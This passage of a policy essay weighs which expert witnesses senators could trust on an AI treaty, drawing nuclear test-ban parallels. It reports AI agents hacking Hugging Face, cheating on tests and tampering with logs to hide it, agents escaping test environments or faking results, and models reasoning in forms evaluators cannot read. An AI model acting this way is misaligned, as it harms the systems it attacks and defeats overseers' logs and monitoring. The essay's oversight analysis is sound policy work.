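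But they work for the British government, and a Senate committee cannot compel them to appear. Many of the Republicans who blocked the Law of the Sea Convention objected to a loss of American sovereignty, and they would probably not accept a foreign agency's word on what American companies may build. The Arms Control Association counts the NATO allies among the test ban's supporters before the 1999 vote, but the Senate still rejected the treaty.

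British findings could still support an American witness's testimony. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, CAISI and the British institute both belong to a network of government testers from nine countries and the European Union, and the network has published a list of agreed practices and open questions. If both got the same result from testing the same model, a senator could cite the American result and point to the British one if anyone suspected White House influence.

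### Independent evaluators before the Senate

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. On 30 September a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee questioned outside experts about the incident, including Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Painter opened by telling senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

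He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The weapons laboratories never had this problem, since a warhead does not behave differently when someone inspects it. An evaluator who tells senators that an AI system passed its tests must also explain why the system could not have cheated.

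Painter had these details because OpenAI let METR examine the incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR test internal models for a wider report on risk, but each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used, according to a repost of METR's summary. JASON faced a similar difficulty in 2009, when commentators suggested that its public summary did not match its classified report. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had both versions, confirmed that they were consistent. No agency has an equivalent right to check METR's public findings against what the companies showed it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents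 in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, was less reassuring about technical limits. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read it to catch deception. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could not interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already found such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. He said nobody had a reliable technical solution. Supporters of an agreement could quote this as a reason to hurry, but opponents could use it to argue that nobody could enforce the limits, much as Jon Kyl used Hecker's refusal to guarantee the warheads.

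Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, supports his warning with figures on how fast AI is improving, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research. Evaluators with limited access often have to rely on the companies' numbers. Apollo also stands to gain from its advice to the Senate, because it recommended more monitoring and independent evaluation and offers both. The advice may still be right, like the laboratory directors' requests for money.

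The third AI safety witness had worked at a leading company. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says that he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly so that he could speak more freely. He gave about a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. His position resembles General Rowny's in 1979, but Rowny had left the SALT talks only weeks before he testified. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, so his inside knowledge was already old by the standards of the field.

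Senators of both parties treated the danger as real, though most of them were probably convinced before the hearing. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 September. He called its conduct "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had also written to OpenAI. At the hearing, Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, while Blumenthal and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, attacked voluntary commitments. Several members backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party.

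The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared her worry. Gallego doubted that a government which restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked. The evaluators could not settle this disagreement. An agreement that bound China would meet Ernst's objection in principle, but she would then have to ask the intelligence agencies whether China was complying.

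Other outside scientists have spoken in private. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported beforehand that Senator Sanders had arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton has the scientific standing that Edward Teller had in 1963, but his position, like Teller's, is well known, so his testimony would surprise few senators.

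### Company leaders and scientists

The companies know most about their models and have been reluctant to discuss them under questioning. Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined his invitation to the September hearing. Two months earlier, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Such meetings may inform senators but don't give them testimony to cite in a debate. The companies also speak through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, gave written testimony to a House subcommittee in June on AI and the security of critical infrastructure (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

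Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators wanted to know how Nvidia's advanced chips had reportedly reached China despite export rules. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, recalled that Huang had personally told committee members that chip smuggling was not an issue. "You don't have credibility here," Ricketts told him, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was at least as hostile. Monitoring an AI agreement might well depend on tracking chips, and Nvidia knows more about where its chips go than most witnesses could. But its chief executive had lost the trust of senators in both parties by reassuring them about smuggling when he had sales to protect.

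Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken the opposite position and asked Congress to regulate his company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. His proposals of 30 November, summarised in the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, would require companies to assess the risks of their models and admit outside evaluators. The government could halt a model that was too powerful to contain, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote the same day that there should be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

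An executive who asks for limits on his own products resembles an Air Force general who offers to give up his missiles. Anthropic also delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may lose ground by waiting, which makes the delay more convincing than the essay. But Anthropic has long asked for regulation, so the proposals surprised no one, and a rich company may find rules easier to meet than a new competitor would. Anthropic first sold shares to the public two weeks before the essay, and its investors now have a large stake in whether buyers trust its models and how far Congress restricts them.

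The political response was poor on both sides. In the conservative National Review, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar has a bill with Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Senators who want a ban may therefore suspect him of protecting his company, and those who want no new rules may suspect him of trying to hold back competitors.

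Company scientists may be more persuasive than their chief executives. In September two company researchers warned publicly that Anthropic and OpenAI were developing AI recklessly. The Associated Press links a series of policy changes by President Trump to the resignation of one of the two, a little-known engineer at Anthropic. The link is uncertain because companies were also disclosing AI break-ins in those weeks. Still, the engineer had recent inside knowledge and, unlike an executive who writes an essay, gave up a well-paid job. Scientists who stay in their jobs could give Congress fresher evidence, but they would risk their careers by contradicting their employers.

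### How the candidates compare

The table applies the five tests to each candidate. Entries in italics are judgements, and the others rest on a candidate's formal position or on the evidence above.

| Witness | Responsible for the technology | Access | Independent of the president | Gain from the answer | Sceptical of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No | By agreement with companies; free for open-weight models | No | *Small; alarm might raise its budget* | *Yes, given its duty to promote American AI* |
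| Weapons laboratories | For warheads, not AI | Secret weapons knowledge; AI models by agreement | Partly: contractors run them, but the government pays | *Moderate; testing AI would bring money* | *No clear record on AI* |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | By agreement with companies | Yes | *Small* | *No* |
| METR and Apollo Research | No | By the companies' consent | Yes | *Moderate; new rules would create work for them* | *No; both are known for warnings* |
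| Company leaders | Yes | Full, for their own models | *Partly; they want contracts and goodwill* | Very large | *Varies by company* |
| Former company scientists | No longer | *Good at first, but soon out of date* | Yes | *Usually small* | *Rarely; most who speak out want limits* |

The candidates who do not answer to the president depend on the companies for current information, or once worked for them. CAISI depends on both the president and the companies. Few of the independent candidates are sceptical of limits, either. Most people who study AI risk for a living do so because they worry about it, and senators who know this will discount their warnings. But they would be very persuasive if they told the Senate that a proposed limit was unnecessary.

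### One authoritative body or several witnesses

The weapons laboratories had custody of the technology they vouched for, but no public body has custody of the leading AI models. Some experts conclude that the government must create one that does before senators can trust anyone's account of AI. Others would rely on agreement among existing witnesses.

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a new federal investigator that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with groups like METR. They write that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that as far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. A witness with the proposed powers could tell senators what he had found without first asking the company. To come close to the weapons laboratories' custody, the new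 body would need to run the leading models on its own secure computers. Its head would also need the legal protection that the directors of those laboratories have.

As CAISSI's troubles show, a president could deprive such a body of money, replace its head or move its staff into the White House. It would also be expensive. The nuclear weapons complex cost about $7 billion in 2011, some 700 times CAISSI's budget, although much of that money paid for production. An agency that tested AI would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world and, like the laboratories, would have a budget to protect.

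Relying on several witnesses would be quicker. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a senator is 60% sure a limit would work and needs to be 80% sure, and that each expert endorses 80% of workable limits and 40% of unworkable ones. One endorsement raises the senator's confidence to 75%, which is not enough, and a second raises it to 86%. As with the chiefs, this holds only if the experts reach their views independently, and METR, Apollo, CAISI and the British institute all depend on access from the same few companies. If those companies withheld the same facts from all of them, a second endorsement would add little, and the senator should stay near 75%. An endorsement from a laboratory director who had run his own classified tests would add more, as would one from a company scientist whose employer stood to lose from the limit.

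AI experts range from people who want a permanent ban to people who want no new rules, and opponents need to persuade only 34 senators to block a treaty. Senators also faced divided experts in the test-ban debates of 1963 and 1999, and in 1999 the rival lists of experts seem to have changed few votes. A senator would find it easier to cite one trusted body than to explain why he believed some witnesses and not others.

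A treaty in the next year or two would have to rely on several witnesses, because nobody could build an equivalent of Los Alamos in that time. A panel like JASON would be a more realistic improvement. Congress could give a group of outside scientists a legal right to the companies' test results and have them review claims by CAISI, the evaluators and the developers. The scientists would not have custody of the models, but they could challenge those who did, as Schwitters challenged the laboratory directors. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, but a treaty would still need many Republican votes, so the panel would need people whom Republicans trust on defence, as the Academies' committee had in Admiral Mies.
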